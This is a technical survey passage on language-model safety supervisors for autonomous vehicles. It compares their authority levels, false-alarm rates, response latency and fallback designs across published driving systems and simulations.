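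An accuracy of 76% doesn't show how many of the errors are missed dangers and how many are false alarms. Suppose SafeVL detected 76% of unsafe plans and wrongly flagged 24% of safe ones. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe, about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct. That is nearly twice the percentage for the calibrated Qwen monitor, but it still means more than 300 false alarms for each correct one.

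Artham and colleagues report a larger gain from fine-tuning. Their system chose the correct safety advice in 52.9% of cases, up from 23.5% before fine-tuning, while three general video models scored 13% to 19%. However, "stop" accounts for about 60% of the keyword instances in their list, so a program that always answered "stop" might score about as well. The list contains only eight instances of "cut-in", too few to show whether fine-tuning helps in the cut-in scenes that would trigger the supervisor.

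## What the verdict is allowed to change

The accuracy a supervisor needs depends on its authority, meaning what its verdict can change about the car's behaviour. A false alarm that is only recorded does no harm on the road, but one that triggers an emergency stop can cause a crash.

### Five levels of authority

| Level | What happens after an unsafe verdict | What a wrong verdict can cost |
|---|---|---|
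| Log or warn | Software records the case or alerts a person | Engineers' time, or a driver who learns to ignore warnings |
| Cap the speed | The planner keeps control but must stay below a limit | Lost time, and faster traffic closing in from behind |
| Veto | The car drops the plan and carries out its fallback | Needless braking, possibly hard |
| Choose | The model picks a driving mode or manoeuvre from a prepared list | A manoeuvre that doesn't suit the scene, such as a lane change into traffic |
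| Issue a new plan | The model's own plan replaces the planner's | Any driving error that no other check stops |

At the first three levels, a wrong "safe" verdict leaves the car no worse off than without a supervisor. At the last two, the model can also lead the car into a danger the planner would have avoided.

The monitors of Elhafsi and colleagues and of Marques and colleagues only wrote their verdicts to a results file, so neither reached the first level in a moving car. *Vision and Language* recommends keeping the model near the lowest level, as a screening layer that flags possible risk.

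*GuidedWAM* (2026) measured the effects of a speed cap on a driving model called DriveWAM, although the cap was a fixed setting, not one chosen by a language model. The cap cut the share of trajectories that went above 7.5 m/s from 22.7% to zero and raised the score for staying on the drivable area from 76.4 to 78.0. But the progress score fell from 87.0 to 82.6 and the comfort score from 73.0 to 63.1, because the car had to slow down within the few seconds that a plan covers. A cap of 5 m/s lowered the comfort score further, to 48.6.

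Letting a language model drive need not be reckless if something else limits the consequences. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around an empty car park. Software rejected every command above 3.5 m/s and would have disarmed the system if the car had stayed above 6 m/s for half a second. A safety driver kept a foot on the brake throughout.

### Needless braking and the vehicle behind

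Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a lorry 25 metres behind at the same speed. The lorry driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If a false alarm makes the car slow at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 2 metres. If the alarm makes the car brake at 8 m/s², the lorry hits it about 3 seconds later at a relative speed of 14 m/s (50 km/h). The lorry would have needed a gap of 48 metres to stop in time.

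Frequent false alarms can lower both a car's safety score and its progress in simulation. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a rule to LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model. The rule braked hard whenever the time to collision fell below 2 seconds. Over 16 CARLA routes, driven five times each, the average driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0 and route completion from 44.9% to 33.7%. The car kept stopping and restarting until the simulator ended routes because the car was blocked. The infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, also fell, from 0.754 to 0.658.

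### SARAD: a small model with a veto

*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lets a small language model's risk estimate override a larger model's suggestion. A learning agent trains on a simulated motorway with the help of a large model that suggests actions such as accelerating or changing lane. A second model, with 0.6 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the suggested action will lead to a collision; no scene label triggers this check. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, simple rules replace the action with hard braking, keeping the lane or restoring a minimum distance, depending on the risk.

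The threshold is hard to set because the small model's scores are too high for ordinary driving. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a crash and 20,000 safe ones, but far fewer than half of all actions in ordinary driving are unsafe. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on the balanced data, so the odds that the action is unsafe are 9 to 1. If only one action in 1,000 is unsafe on the road, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the true probability is about 0.9%.

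Wu and colleagues also tried a checker that combined decision trees with logistic regression and used no language model. In the second half of training, episodes lasted an average of 24.9 seconds out of a possible 40 with the small language model, and 24.4 with the simpler checker. The learning curves come from one training run per version, so the half-second difference could easily be chance. The results do not include collision rates or false alarms, which are needed to judge a veto.

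### GuardAD: ask again instead of stopping

GuardAD reverses the roles, with a layer of logical rules checking a language model that drives. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, describe the steps:

1. Perception software turns the camera image into true-or-false statements, such as "a bicycle is approaching in front".
2. Rules turn the statements into requirements. An approaching bicycle, for example, means that the car must slow down or stop.
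3. A statistical model weighs the requirements from the last four time steps, so that a developing hazard counts for more than a single frame would suggest.
4. If the driving model's action breaks a requirement, software adds the requirement to the prompt and asks the model again.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using the same rules. They used DriveLM as the driving model and a set of recorded accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists:

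| Response to a broken rule | Accident rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 42.4 |
| Ask the model again | 35.6% | 52.2 |
| Take the model's best remaining action | 40.3% | 51.2 |
| Force a conservative action, such as a stop | 28.7% | 38.2 |

The forced stop prevented the most accidents but pushed the task score below that of the unguarded model. Asking the model again kept most of the safety gain and improved the task score. The accident figures come from GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer would have led to an accident, not from measured crashes, and no vehicle was following the stopping car. In a closed-loop test in CARLA, GuardAD improved a very weak driver, raising the share of completed routes from 8.5% to 12.3%.

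A label-triggered supervisor could borrow the idea by sending the reason for its verdict back to the planner, for example as an added speed limit or a blocked area, and letting the planner try again. The planner must be able to accept such constraints, and the retry takes time. GuardAD calls a large model a second time and uses the new answer as the action without checking it.

### LAP: a choice between two driving modes

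LAP lets a language model choose how the planner drives, but not which path it takes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built it for simulated racing on a copy of the Macau Grand Prix circuit and describe it in *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving*. The planner has a fast mode, which treats other cars as points and quickly searches a few possible paths, and a careful mode, which accounts for the full outline of every vehicle. The model picks the mode and can also raise or lower the reference speed by a fixed amount. Software calls the model once a second and also on detecting an obstacle, while the controller acts up to 100 times a second.

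Li and colleagues measured what the wrong mode costs by having each mode overtake 20 times at each traffic density:

| Opponents | Fast mode succeeds | Careful mode succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 95% |

The opposite mistake slows the car. A planner that always considered full outlines took 526 seconds to complete a lap, compared with 269 for LAP, but it had no collisions and LAP had one. The race rules permit collisions as long as the car can continue, so a road car would need a different balance between speed and safety.

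The model chosen for LAP, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with expert choices in 48% of cases on its own and in 97% when the prompt included similar past situations. At one decision a second, a 3% error rate would still mean about eight wrong choices per lap. Each would last until the next answer a second later, and at its average speed the car would travel 24 metres in that time. In heavy traffic, it would be safer to make the careful mode the default and require a confident answer to leave it.

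### LeAD: taking over from a planner that is stuck

LeAD calls its language model much later than a label-triggered design would, after the car has already stopped. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LeAD*, set out four stages:

1. The ordinary planner, an end-to-end network, tries to handle the situation.
2. If it can't, a safety controller brings the car to a protective stop.
3. If the car is still waiting after a set time, software calls the language model, GPT-4o-mini.
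4. The model picks a manoeuvre, and a second safety controller carries it out with looser margins.

The model reads a text description of the lanes, the traffic signals and each road user's type, rough position and heading, and chooses from a fixed list that includes "lane change left", "decelerate" and "hold". Each item comes with a preset steering curve, target speed and duration, so the model doesn't draw a path itself. The second controller still has to avoid collisions, but it gives the car more freedom to act than the first does. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the car is moving slowly.

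They ran the system with and without the language model on long routes in three CARLA towns:

| Town | Driving score, without → with | Route completion, without → with | Infraction multiplier, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 19.7 → 25.4 | 51.3% → 64.6% | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| Town02 | 44.5 → 55.5 | 51.3% → 79.0% | 0.88 → 0.65 |
| Town04 | 71.3 → 74.5 | 85.5% → 88.7% | 0.84 → 0.84 |

With the model, the car covered 54% more of the route in Town02, but its infraction multiplier, which is 1 for a drive without violations, fell from 0.88 to 0.65. The model got the car moving again, and at least in that town the extra movement came with many more violations.

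The comparison also doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because removing the model also removed the takeover with looser margins. A simple timer that let the car creep forward under the second controller might have freed the car in many of the same places, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

The model also sometimes chose "hold" for so long that the simulator counted the car as blocked. In Town01 and Town02, the car was blocked more often with the model than without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this caution helped avoid collisions, but the infraction figures give little support for that.

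### Steins;Gate Drive: a decision that rules can cancel

A slow model's decision may no longer fit the scene by the time it arrives. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, therefore have the model attach conditions to its decision. In a simulated motorway, software first works out what could happen after each possible action, including less pleasant variants in which a neighbour brakes hard or cuts in. The language model selects one of these futures and returns a record with the following fields:

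- an action and the time for which it applies
- conditions that must stay true, such as a gap of at least 12 metres to the vehicle in front
- conditions that end the decision at once, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds
- a fallback action
- a level of authority (low, medium or high).

At every step, rules compare the record with the current traffic. They cancel the decision if it has expired, a required condition fails, a stop condition comes true, or the scene has drifted too far from the forecast. The car then takes a fallback action within one step, and software requests a new decision from the model. The authority level changes only how much drift the rules allow, so a stop condition still cancels a decision with high authority.

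If the model's output doesn't fit the required format, software discards the whole record and uses the action that the software itself ranked highest. But the model supplies the conditions along with the decision, so it could set a stop condition that is met too late. The system would still need fixed limits that the model can't loosen.

The tests don't show that any of this prevents crashes. With GPT-5.4 mini, all ten drives in every setting ended without a collision, but so did the drives in which the model chose each action as it went along. Switching off the drift check made no difference either. Each drive lasted only 20 steps, and ten out of ten drives without a collision are compatible with a true success rate of 72%. When decisions stayed valid for 12 seconds instead of 1, average speed fell from 73 to 50 km/h.

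### A supervisor that never stepped in

*Causal Scene Narration* contains a warning for anyone who measures a supervisor by its effect on the driving score. The main subject of the study is a way of rewriting the text that LMDrive receives, so that "turn left" and "pedestrian ahead" become one instruction to turn left but yield first. Li and colleagues also tested a supervisor that worked by rules and contained no language model. It had two reasons to take over:

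- The route called for a turn at the next junction, but the planned path pointed less than 20 degrees in that direction.
- The car was applying the throttle but had hardly moved for 1.5 seconds.

In either case, CARLA's built-in driver would take control, following the Simplex pattern of a trusted backup. It would drive 40% slower and without lane changes for at least 20 steps (about 1 second), then hand back control once the condition cleared.

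Adding the supervisor to one version of LMDrive raised the driving score slightly, from 32.5 to 33.2, and the infraction score from 0.754 to 0.787. Li and colleagues logged 96 route runs, and neither of the two conditions was met in any of them, which is a reason to doubt that the conditions caused the gains.

The software around the supervisor kept steering below 80% and throttle below 90% of the maximum at every step, regardless of conditions. With the rewritten text, LMDrive steered earlier and more sharply around hazards, but these limits apparently cut the manoeuvres short. The driving score fell from 40.5 to 35.7. Li and colleagues call the drop systematic, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly and they didn't rerun the test without the limits, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

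A test of a label-triggered supervisor should record every call, verdict and intervention. It should also include a version of the system with the same limits and fallback software but no language model. Otherwise, the effect of a permanent speed limit could be mistaken for the model's good judgement.

### When planner and supervisor disagree

These systems settle disagreements in different ways:

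| System | In charge by default | What changes this | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeAD | Planner | The car stays stopped past a time limit | The preset duration of the chosen manoeuvre |
| LAP | Planner, in the mode last chosen | A new answer from the model | Until the next answer |
| GuardAD | Driving model | An action breaks a rule | One repeated question |
| Steins;Gate Drive | The model's stored decision | A rule cancels it | Until a new decision arrives |
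| Supervisor in *Causal Scene Narration* | Driving model | Wrong direction, or no movement | At least 1 second, then until the condition clears |

If the planner wins by default, any danger the supervisor misses goes through. If the supervisor has to approve every plan in a labelled scene, the car can't continue normally until the supervisor answers. Adding a model to choose between them doesn't remove the problem, because that model can favour one side. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to choose between a planner's intention and a human driver's, or merge the two. In a test with a simulated human who was right in only a quarter of cases, o3 accepted all the human's correct plans, but one in five of the human plans it accepted was wrong.

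A planner may produce a new trajectory ten times a second, so a verdict that takes 2 seconds to arrive applies to a plan that is 20 versions old. The software has to store the plan with the question and, when the verdict arrives, check whether the current plan still has the feature that the model objected to. If the planner has already started to brake, the software should discard an old "unsafe" verdict.

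A takeover needs both a minimum and a maximum duration. If it ends as soon as the danger measure improves, the planner may speed up again and cause another veto, much like the stop-and-go driving under the time-to-collision rule. A minimum duration prevents this rapid switching. A maximum is needed because a language model that must approve the return of control could hold the car indefinitely, as LeAD's model sometimes did.

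Returning control to the planner after a fixed time is risky if the planner would still choose the action the supervisor rejected. A fast check of the new plan is safer. *AutoAgent0* returns to normal driving only once a plan passes its rules. The car also needs a smooth transition, because a planner that resumes at 10 m/s in traffic moving at 30 m/s faces a different situation from the one before the veto.

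If the software treats a missing answer as "safe", a network failure switches the supervisor off without anyone noticing. If it treats a missing answer as "unsafe", every failed call makes the car slow down. At the rate of nine cut-ins an hour that de Gelder and colleagues counted, and with 1% of calls failing, the car would slow down needlessly once every 11 hours of driving. After a single failed call, it seems reasonable to leave the planner in charge under the usual distance rules. Repeated failures would justify a lower speed, since the car has lost a safeguard it was supposed to have. AESOP instead keeps fallback plans ready while it waits for the model.

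### Should the model only be able to add caution?

The supervisor can do less damage if it is allowed to slow the car down but never to speed it up, loosen a safety margin or start a lane change. An invented object can then cause a needless delay but can't send the car through a red light. The distance rules still apply, and engineers only have to show that the restrictions are harmless, not that every manoeuvre a language model might propose is safe.

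Slowing down isn't always the cautious choice. A car that stops on a level crossing, in a junction or in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. According to the model's output in one scene tested by Nguyen and colleagues, stopping in a closed motorway lane would avoid an immediate collision but would block following traffic and force the car to merge later from a standstill. A supervisor that can only slow or stop the car also couldn't produce LeAD's gains in route completion, which came from letting a stopped car move.

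Simulators tend to understate the danger of driving too slowly. In Qiu and Schotten's experiments, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, finished all its motorway drives without a collision at an average speed of 9.5 km/h. The other vehicles followed a standard car-following model that keeps a distance from whatever is in front. On a real motorway, drivers sometimes look away, so driving that slowly would be dangerous.

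Limiting how hard the supervisor can brake addresses much of this objection. For example, it could request a lower speed and up to 2 m/s² of deceleration. The fast distance rules would still handle emergency braking, and a full stop would require a suitable place. In the lorry example, a false alarm would then shorten the gap by less than 2 metres.

But gentle braking only works early. In the first section's cut-in, where a 40-metre gap was closing at 10 m/s, a supervisor with this limit would have to start braking within 1.5 seconds to avoid contact. In the second section's tighter cut-in, the car already needed to brake at 5 m/s² when the label appeared, so even an instant, correct verdict would have come too late for gentle braking to avoid contact.

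## Whether the answer arrives in time

When the "cut-in" label appears in the tight cut-in, the gap is 10 metres and closing at 10 m/s. After 0.8 seconds it is 2 metres, and avoiding contact would take 25 m/s² of braking, while tyres on a dry road can provide only roughly 8 to 10 m/s².

If the other road user holds its speed, the longest the car can wait before braking is

$$t_{\text{available}} = \frac{g}{v} - \frac{v}{2b}$$

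where $g$ is the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $b$ the braking. The first term is the time to collision. The second is the part of it that the car needs for the braking itself.

| Hazard | Gap | Closing speed | Time available, braking at 8 m/s² | Time available, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cut-in, when the label appears | 10 m | 10 m/s | 0.4 s | None |
| Looser cut-in from the first section | 40 m | 10 m/s | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |
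| Roadworks blocking the lane ahead | 300 m | 30 m/s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s |

Roadworks leave several seconds for an answer, and a language model could be useful there because a distance rule can't interpret a sign that closes the lane. In the tight cut-in, everything from the call to the brakes' response has to fit into 0.4 seconds. The share t in the first section's formula can't exceed the share of flagged failures in which the total delay is shorter than the time available.

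### Where the time goes

The software steps around the model take almost no time. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.9 milliseconds for building a prompt and 2.1 milliseconds for parsing the answer. The model is far slower. In *TALSC* (2026), which measured a model with 3 billion parameters on a workstation graphics card, the time depends on the number of tokens (words or parts of words, and small patches of an image) that go in and come out. The car then needs time to respond. In *DrivingBench*, the Corolla's steering wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change when the car was moving, and 4.0 seconds when it had been standing still.

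| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label confirmation | The condition has to hold before the label turns on | 500 ms in the tight cut-in, already spent |
| Prompt building | Software writes the scene and the plan into a prompt | 0.9 ms |
| Network | Data travels to a remote model and back | Zero if the model runs in the car |
| Reading the input | The model processes images and text | 489 ms for 1,000 tokens |
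| Writing the answer | The model produces one token after another | 66 ms per token |
| Parsing | Software extracts the verdict | 2.1 ms |
| Actuation | Brakes or steering respond | 1.9 s for steering in the Corolla |

With these figures, a one-token verdict such as "unsafe" means a delay of 0.56 seconds before the brakes start to respond. By then the gap in the tight cut-in is 4.4 metres and the car needs to brake at 11 m/s². If the model writes a 50-token explanation before its verdict, the answer takes 3.9 seconds.

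*TALSC* also covers a 72-billion-parameter model on a remote server. It generates tokens slightly faster, at 50 milliseconds each, but each call adds a fixed delay of 933 milliseconds, which probably includes some network time because the measurements used a commercial service. A one-token verdict takes 1.3 seconds. The two models take equally long to produce about 50 tokens, so the small onboard model is faster only for shorter answers.

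### Why a written reason takes so long

A language model can process a prompt's tokens largely in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports that on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, each written token takes 0.029 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.092 for 8 billion and 0.187 for 14 billion. Fifty tokens of reasoning would therefore take 1.5, 4.6 or 9.4 seconds.

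*OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo spends 78.5% of its computing time generating text. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) puts the share at about 91% for two robot models that reason in writing. Across the robot models in that benchmark, model size explained only 9% of the variation in delay on a Jetson. The number of passes through the model mattered more, so a smaller model that writes just as much may save little time.

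A model can give a verdict much faster if it leaves out the reason. A drone-guidance model in *LiteVLA-H* (2026), running on a Jetson, takes 51 milliseconds to produce a single-token command and 150 to 165 milliseconds to produce a sentence. Jev's verdicts in *Drive the Thoughts* were also fast because they left out the reason. But models often judge better after reasoning in writing, as the AESOP results below show.

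The strongest general-purpose models are slower still. In *DrivingBench*, the median time from a model's previous tool call to its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. In a car park, at walking or jogging pace, the car moved about 4 metres between the last image available to Astra and the moment its command took effect. At 30 m/s, a car covers 147 metres in 4.9 seconds.

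### The slowest answers matter more than the average

The average delay determines how much computing power the car needs, but avoiding a collision depends on how long one particular call takes, so engineers look at tail latency, the delay of the slowest answers. In measurements by Cui and colleagues, a call to GPT-4o took 1.58 seconds on average, but 5% of calls took 2.94 seconds or longer. If a hazard leaves 2 seconds for an answer, many calls will be too slow even though the average is fast enough. At nine cut-ins an hour, a car would wait 2.94 seconds or longer for an answer about once every two hours.

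Answers may also be slower in dangerous scenes. A crowded scene produces a longer prompt and often a longer explanation, and a remote model takes longer to reach where mobile coverage is poor. A supervisor that is fast on average could therefore still answer late in the scenes that matter most.

A hard deadline limits the damage from a late answer, because once it passes, the software stops waiting and acts on a default. The deadline can't be the same for every call, because 2 seconds is too long for the tight cut-in and needlessly short for distant roadworks. The software could calculate the deadline from the formula above before each call, and skip the call if the time available is shorter than the model's fastest response time.

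### Simulators that stop the clock

Many closed-loop tests leave out the delay, because the simulator pauses while the model computes. *DriveWLA* (2026) tests the same driving model on 436 scenarios with and without these pauses. The model scored 41.47 with pauses and 29.40 when the simulation kept running for the 1.73 seconds that each answer took on average. Without pauses, route completion and comfort got worse, while the scores for collisions and time to collision improved, perhaps because the car didn't get as far.

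*SWIFT* (2026) adds fixed delays to a driving model on Bench2Drive:

| Delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 75.62 | 52.12% |
| 0.5 s | 50.24 | Not stated |
| 1.0 s | 11.32 | 0.91% |

These results are for a model that drives the car. Every command arrived late, and the model couldn't make its next decision until the previous one had taken effect. A late supervisor should do less harm than a late driver because the planner keeps driving normally in the meantime, but the supervisor's answer may come too late to help.

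Engineers can include the delay in a simulation and still keep tests repeatable. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a simulator that advances in fixed steps and keeps applying the old steering, throttle and brake commands for as many steps as the computation would have taken. To test a supervisor this way, the simulator would let the planner keep driving for those steps and then deliver the supervisor's answer.

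### AESOP: keep the options open while waiting

AESOP, introduced in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to control a vehicle in a way that accounts for the language model's delay. It combines a fast detector, a slow language model and a controller that keeps several escape routes open until the language model answers. The system calls the language model when a situation is unfamiliar rather than when a scene label appears, and the model chooses among fallbacks instead of judging a planned trajectory. The closed-loop experiments used drones, and AESOP was tested on driving only later, on Fail2Drive.

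**The fast detector.** The detector compares the embedding of each new observation, $e_t$, with stored embeddings from normal operation, $e_i$. The simplest version of the anomaly score is

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^{\top} e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A high score therefore means that nothing in the store resembles the current scene. Sinha and colleagues mostly used the five closest matches instead of one. They scored every stored observation against all the others and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores fell below. About one normal observation in 20 would still trigger a call, which is tolerable because a call doesn't by itself force a fallback.

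The slow reasoner is a language model that receives a text description of the scene and the available fallbacks. It returns either "continue" or the number of one fallback. In a text-only test with an air taxi, GPT-4 correctly called for a fallback in 65% of the dangerous anomalies when it answered at once and in 89% when it reasoned in writing first. False alarms rose from 6% to 10% with written reasoning.

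**The controller.** A predictive controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. AESOP's controller plans one normal trajectory, numbered 0, and one recovery trajectory for each fallback $i$ in a set $Y$. In simplified notation, it solves

$$\min \; C(x^0, u^0)$$

subject to

$$x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k), \qquad x^i_k \in X, \qquad u^i_k \in U$$

$$x^i_{T+1} \in X_R^i \quad \text{for every } i \in Y$$

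$$u^i_0 = u^0_0 \quad \text{for every } i \in Y$$

$$u^i_{0:K} = u^j_{0:K} \quad \text{for all } i, j \in Y$$

Here $x$ is the state of the vehicle, $u$ the control input, and $C$ the cost of the normal trajectory, such as distance from the goal. The first line of constraints keeps every trajectory physically possible and within the safety limits. The second makes each recovery trajectory end in its own safe region, such as an empty field, within the planning horizon $T$. The third requires the vehicle's next action to fit both the normal plan and all the recovery plans.

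The last constraint accounts for the language model's delay. All recovery plans must share the same actions until $K$, the longest time the model may take, so the vehicle can start those actions without knowing which fallback the model will choose. Once the detector raises an alarm, the controller shortens $K$ and $T$ at every step, which keeps the fallbacks available while the model works. In practice, the vehicle usually slows down.

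Sinha and colleagues proved that the vehicle then stays within its limits and reaches the chosen region no more than $T+1$ steps after the alarm. The proof requires an accurate model of the vehicle's motion, a feasible plan at the start, an answer within $K$, and safe regions where the vehicle can remain indefinitely. A landed drone meets the last condition, but a car stopped in a motorway lane doesn't.

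### What AESOP achieved

To test the detector on driving scenes, Sinha and colleagues reused the CARLA drives with false stop signs and traffic lights on trucks from the 2023 study by Elhafsi and colleagues:

| Detector | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, immediate answer | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning | 89% | 10% |
| MPNet embeddings (text) | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings (text) | 95% | 5% |
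| CLIP embeddings (image) | 86% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings, routes missing from the store | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP embeddings, routes missing from the store | 99% | 57% |

Mistral would do worse in a car than its result suggests. The simulator gave the text detectors correct object descriptions, while GPT-4V had to work from images. Mistral's accuracy was only about 70% when it used the output of a real object detector. On new routes, CLIP treated harmless visual differences as anomalies, so it would be a poor trigger in a city the car hasn't visited.

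On a Jetson, the object detector took 0.025 seconds, MPNet 0.028 and the controller 0.023, fast enough to repeat the cycle ten times a second. Mistral, which did well on the driving scenes, took 0.32 seconds, more than ten times as long as MPNet, the model used in the drone. GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning took 3.10 seconds on average over the network, and GPT-4 took 18.88.

Sinha and colleagues then simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the language model was allowed 1.5 seconds. They counted how often the drone reached the fallback region that the model chose:

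| Controller | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The middle row shows why prepared fallbacks aren't enough. That controller always had some feasible recovery plan, but it kept heading for its goal during the 1.5 seconds. In one flight, the model chose a field that was within reach when the software sent the question. By the time the answer came, the controller had switched to plans for other landing sites, and the drone crashed outside the field.

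The 100% result follows from the design, because the simulated delay never exceeded $K$. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 calls and set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, which covers 95% of them. No call exceeded the limit in their flights, but about one in 20 would in regular use, and the guarantee would not hold for those calls. They did not settle what the controller should do after a timeout.

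A longer $K$ also requires a lower speed or more space. At 30 m/s, a car travels 129 metres during a 4.3-second wait and another 56 metres while braking to a stop at 8 m/s². To be sure it can still stop after the wait, the car needs 185 metres of clear road, or it has to slow down before the answer arrives. In the tight cut-in, the same rule would make the car brake hard at once, so the language model would only influence what happens next, such as when the car speeds up again.

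### REINS: reuse earlier decisions

Other systems avoid the wait by reusing earlier answers. In REINS, a language model writes driving rules that software stores and reuses. One rule slows the car when a vehicle in the next lane is less than 2 metres away and moving sideways faster than 0.3 m/s. REINS is a planner, so the language model helps decide how the car drives and doesn't check a separate plan.

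At each step, the software describes the scene with variables such as time to collision and looks for matching rules. If it finds any, it ranks the actions they recommend, simulates the best few with a learned model of traffic and picks one, all in 1.9 to 4.6 milliseconds on average. If it finds no good match, it asks GPT-4o for a new rule, tests the rule in the same traffic model and stores it if it passes.

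Cui and colleagues ran the system for 1,000 episodes of simulated motorway driving:

| Episodes | Rules stored at the end | Steps that called the model | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 113 | 70.0% | 7.05% |
| 251–500 | 127 | 48.4% | 6.11% |
| 501–750 | 138 | 25.0% | 5.83% |
| 751–1,000 | 145 | 12.8% | 5.67% |

With the original 88 rules and no new ones, 9.63% of episodes had a collision, so the added rules helped. However, the simulation paused during each call, so the new rule was ready before traffic moved again. On the road, the call would run in the background for about 1.6 seconds while the car used a fallback action. The collision rates therefore don't show how safe the system would be during those waits.

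A stored rule applies to scenes with similar measurements, even when their causes differ. One car may drift towards the lane because of roadworks and another because its driver is asleep, but if the speeds and distances match, the software will apply the same rule to both. Rules also transfer poorly. When Cui and colleagues started the motorway simulation with rules from recordings of real German traffic, the system called the model in 86.2% of steps at first, and 11.84% of episodes had a collision. By the end, the collision rate had fallen to 6.21% with new rules, compared with 11.20% without them.

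### LSRE: train a small detector on the model's verdicts

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moves the language model's work to the training stage. A vision-language model labelled every tenth frame of simulated drives as safe or unsafe, and the frames in between received the same label. A small classifier then learned to reproduce these labels from the internal state of a world model, a network that summarises the camera images and predicts how the scene will develop over the next 50 frames, or 5 seconds.

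The detector takes a median of 9.44 milliseconds per verdict, and 95% of verdicts take less than 11.91 milliseconds. GPT-5-mini, which Cheng and colleagues called over the internet for comparison, took a median of 2.9 seconds, and 95% of its verdicts took less than 3.7 seconds. The detector is fast enough to check every frame, so it doesn't need a scene label to trigger it.

The test covered three situations in which the car has to follow a social or temporary rule. The false alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and recall that Cheng and colleagues report:

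| Situation | Unsafe frames flagged, LSRE | Unsafe frames flagged, GPT-5-mini | Safe frames flagged, LSRE | Safe frames flagged, GPT-5-mini | Warning before onset, LSRE | Warning before onset, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle behind | 98.6% | 84.1% | 25% | 2% | 1.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Construction zone | 91.6% | 90.4% | 15% | Under 1% | 3.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Stopped school bus | 93.1% | 96.7% | 6% | 2% | 2.8 s | 0.5 s |

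LSRE gives much earlier warnings but also flags more safe frames, which may be partly because the same warnings count toward both results. A warning 3 seconds before the official start of a hazard is recorded as early detection, but also as a false alarm. On 30 minutes of ordinary driving, LSRE flagged 8.29% of frames. Hysteresis reduced this to 0.98%, which is still about 18 seconds of alarm. The detector did not control the car, so the test doesn't show how these alarms would have affected the driving.

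The detector depends on its training data. Cheng and colleagues also tested different-looking versions of the three situations, with only ten training clips for each. In the new construction zones, LSRE's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 72.6%, and it flagged about a third of the safe frames. GPT-5-mini's accuracy also fell there, to 79.4%, but it needed no training clips. For a hazard outside the three categories, such as foam boxes falling from a tricycle, engineers could change the language model's prompt, whereas LSRE would need new labels and retraining.

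### DRIFT: drive with or without the language model

*DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that can use a language model's output when it is available and a substitute when it isn't. The language model is very small, with 135 million parameters, and describes what the car should do and why. The planner receives a numerical summary of the model's internal state instead of the text. A second, lighter module learns to predict that summary from the driving system's view of the scene, and the planner can use this prediction as the substitute.

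On a Jetson, a planning step takes 35 milliseconds without the language model and 172 with it. Both would fit into the 0.4 seconds of the tight cut-in. The scores on Bench2Drive barely depend on the language model:

| Language model runs | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.97 | 86.5% |
| Every second frame | 97.03 | 89.4% |
| Every frame | 96.06 | Not stated |

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues chose the every-second-frame setting on the same benchmark they used to measure its gain of about 1 point, so they treat that gain as indicative only. Most of the gain came from scenes that require negotiation. On 15 routes with a left turn across oncoming traffic, the score rose from 84.5 to 96.9. The language model made almost no difference on NAVSIM's standard set and AlpaSim, two test sets based on real driving data.

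With this design, a late or missing answer never holds up the planner. But the substitute can only predict what the language model would typically contribute to scenes like those in training. So when the language model is off or late, the car has no second source of judgement about a strange scene.

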